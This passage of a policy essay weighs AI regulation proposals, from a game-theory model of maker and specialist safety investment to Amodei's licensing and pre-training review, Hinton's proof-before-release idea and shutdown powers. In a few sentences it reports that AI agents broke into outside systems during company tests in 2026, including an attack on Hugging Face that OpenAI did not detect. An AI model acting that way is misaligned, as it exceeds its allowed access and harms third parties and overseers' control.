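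Each player tries to maximise its share of revenue minus its own costs, and the maker can predict how the specialist will respond. If a rule requires the specialist to bring the product up to a standard, the maker can do less and leave the specialist to make up the difference.

The following illustration uses the costs and revenue from one of their worked games, in arbitrary units, and leaves out performance. If the maker invests *m* in safety and the specialist adds *a*, the final level is *m* + *a*. The players split the revenue equally, so

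maker's profit = ½(*m* + *a*) − *m*²

specialist's profit = ½(*m* + *a*) − *a*²

Each extra unit of safety earns a player half a unit of revenue, but each unit costs more than the last. With no rule, each player stops at 0.25 units, so final safety is 0.5 and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.45, which the unregulated product already meets. If the maker invests nothing, the specialist must add all 0.45. The maker then receives half of 0.45 and has no costs, so its profit rises to 0.225 and it stops investing. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it stays in business. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45, even though the specialist obeys the rule.

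| Minimum safety level | Maker invests | Specialist adds | Final safety | Maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.45 for the specialist | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.023 |
| 0.2 for the maker, 0.45 for the specialist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.5 for the maker, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

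In this game, any minimum for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. Below 0.375, the maker earns more by investing as before, and above 0.5, the rule requires more safety than the market provided. Adding a minimum of 0.2 for the maker prevents the loss, but a minimum of 0.1 would be too low.

The last row shows why companies might want a strict rule. Both earn more when each has to invest 0.5, but neither would invest that much with only the other's promise to do the same. If the maker invested 0.5 voluntarily, the specialist would add only 0.25, and the maker's profit would fall to 0.125. Under the rule, each company can count on the other to invest 0.5.

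Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game with costs of this general form, some weak rule on the specialist reduces safety, if both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation. The result does not hold if the market gives them no reason to invest in safety, because there is then no safety investment for the rule to reduce. A rule on the maker alone never reduces safety in their model. A weak rule on the specialist can still reduce safety when the two companies negotiate how to share the revenue.

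The result also depends on treating safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. Laufer writes in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that a medical software firm cannot easily find weaknesses it inherits from the underlying model. A specialist that can't make up for a careless maker might refuse to buy from it, which would give the maker a reason to keep investing. The main analysis includes only one maker and one specialist, so it leaves out competition between makers, which could have the same effect. It also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and always enforces the rule. Laufer says the model does not measure the effect of any existing law, and no one seems to have tested it on real companies.

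Still, it is a useful warning about proposals to regulate only the uses of AI. Lorica prefers to apply existing laws to AI products in each industry, which would put most of the burden on specialists. SB 53 applies to makers, and EU law applies to both makers and specialists, so neither is the arrangement most likely to backfire in this way.

### Amodei's two proposals

In June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that reporting duties were no longer enough. He wants an authority like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside experts would test the largest models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, to escape human control, and to automate research that could make these dangers worse. A government could block or reverse a model's release if the risk was unacceptable.

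Anthropic published a more detailed framework with the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire at least one independent evaluator.

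The June proposal concentrated on release. By November, after several companies' agents had broken into outside systems during tests, Amodei wanted legal duties to begin earlier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his five principles:

- Developers assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release.
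- Government agencies or licensed testers examine the models, and regulators can block training and internal use as well as release.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank examiners do.
- Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors.
- An agency sets thresholds of capability, and a developer may not pass one without matching improvements in safety.

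The change brings Amodei closer to CFG's position. The regulator he proposes would have had power over the tests and internal use that went wrong in 2026. But it could have prevented those failures only if it had recognised the danger in time, which OpenAI's own staff did not do.

An expert group that Newsom appointed reached similar conclusions. On 18 November it recommended that California set minimum standards itself, instead of relying on each company's framework, and require independent testing throughout training, development and use. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that under the proposals the state could also order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement. Legislators would still have to pass these measures.

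### Proof before release, or rules from the industry

Hinton's proposal would require developers to prove more than Amodei's. Tom's Guide's *We would have been better off never developing it* reports that Hinton told *The Guardian* a company should give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm before releasing it. Hinton's regulator would have to weigh benefits and harms across everything people do with the model, while Amodei's would look for unacceptable danger in a few areas.

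Trials could measure some of the effects on users, but the risk of rare disasters is much harder to measure. Suppose an average use is worth 10 cents to society and the worst misuse would do $10 billion in damage. Ignoring all other harms, the model does more good than harm only if that misuse happens less than once in 100 billion uses. Under the 3/*p* rule, showing this by ordinary testing would take 300 billion trials without a failure. An authority would have to rely on other evidence, such as the results of attacks by experts or proof that the model lacks an ability the misuse requires.

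Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory body for the industry. American stockbrokers already have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. A similar body for AI could employ people who understand the latest models and could change its rules faster than a legislature. But its members would be competitors with a shared interest in lenient rules, so its effectiveness would depend largely on whether a public agency could overrule it. Amodei says nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and that a single company breaking the rules could endanger the public.

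### Vague definitions

A law against recursive self-improvement has to define what it prohibits. Lorica asks whether it would cover a programmer who uses an AI agent to improve a training system, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. Anthropic already uses AI for much of its programming, so a broad definition could stop ordinary work. If the law covered only AI working without people, a company could easily avoid it by having an employee approve each step.

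Amodei's waiting period avoids part of this problem because it depends on how capable the new model is, regardless of how much people take part in the research. But someone must decide what counts as "much more capable", and his essay doesn't propose values for the thresholds.

A threshold in computing operations is clear but becomes outdated. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes 10²⁶ and falls outside SB 53. Anthropic would therefore review its thresholds every year and eventually base them on ability. Ability would be a better measure of danger, but developers might not know whether a model was covered until they had trained and tested it.

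### Advantages for the largest companies

Critics suspect that strict rules would protect the companies that helped write them. This would be regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says that laws written for laboratories with large legal teams let those laboratories shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker. He also objects that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

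Costs are one way this could happen. Hinton says in Financial Express' *Same as pharma* that drug companies do about a billion dollars' worth of work to win approval, and that AI should have at least something similar. A billion dollars is two years' revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, but a company many times larger could pay it easily.

Amodei proposes exempting smaller companies. This protects a start-up at first, but the company then faces all the costs at once when it crosses the threshold. Anthropic already follows some of the rules he proposes, so it would have less to change than some of its rivals. That gives it a commercial reason to support the rules, though they could still reduce harm.

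There are fewer safeguards against bad decisions by officials. Amodei's June proposal would limit the power to block a model to the four named dangers and include protection against favouritism. The export order against Anthropic that month gave little explanation, which shows why such safeguards matter. A duty to publish reasons, a right of appeal and a time limit on emergency orders would make the power to block models harder to abuse. They would also take time, and the delay could allow harm if the danger was real.

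### Fixing the rules too early

Early rules may concentrate on the wrong dangers. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. SB 53 left more for companies to decide, and Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, thought its flexibility would let companies fill in the requirements as good practice developed. Two years after the veto, Newsom's experts included shutdown powers in their recommendations.

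This change can support either side. Legislators learned from the incidents of 2026, so the rules they write now can address failures that nobody had documented in 2024. But they also went those two years without a shutdown requirement that they may soon adopt anyway. Such a requirement would not necessarily have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were responsible.

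Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggests that companies treat safety practices like software. They should adopt rough rules early and keep revising them as they see where the rules fail, because waiting for mature research could take decades. He thinks critics should pay less attention to whether the first version is rigorous and more to how often companies revise it and whether they resolve its open questions. The restrictions themselves would then be corrected through use. This works better for company policies than for statutes, which may take years to amend, but a company can also revise a rule to make it easier to meet.

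Amodei accepts that detailed rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024, when no one knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. He now thinks the evidence is strong enough to justify them. The events of 2026 support him on cyberattacks. But he writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious danger from autonomous AI may not be far behind, so the rules he proposes for those areas would still be based partly on prediction.

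Another proposal would legally require developers to keep a model in public use for three to nine months, and learn from that use, before using it for their own research. Lorica doubts that this would work, because the public does not give a model access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems. The delay could show how the model behaves with customers but leave its riskiest use, in the developer's own research, untested.

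### What Congress could pass

Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum, leaving states free to demand more in most areas. He also thinks obeying that law should not protect a company from lawsuits. President Trump opposes binding rules. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate after the November 2026 elections. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

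Wiblin, who favours strong regulation, thinks a few narrower measures could attract that many votes. Whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports to Congress would make more information available, much as SB 53 does. He also expects support for requiring companies to protect their model weights from theft before they train more powerful models, which would write a conditional pause into law.
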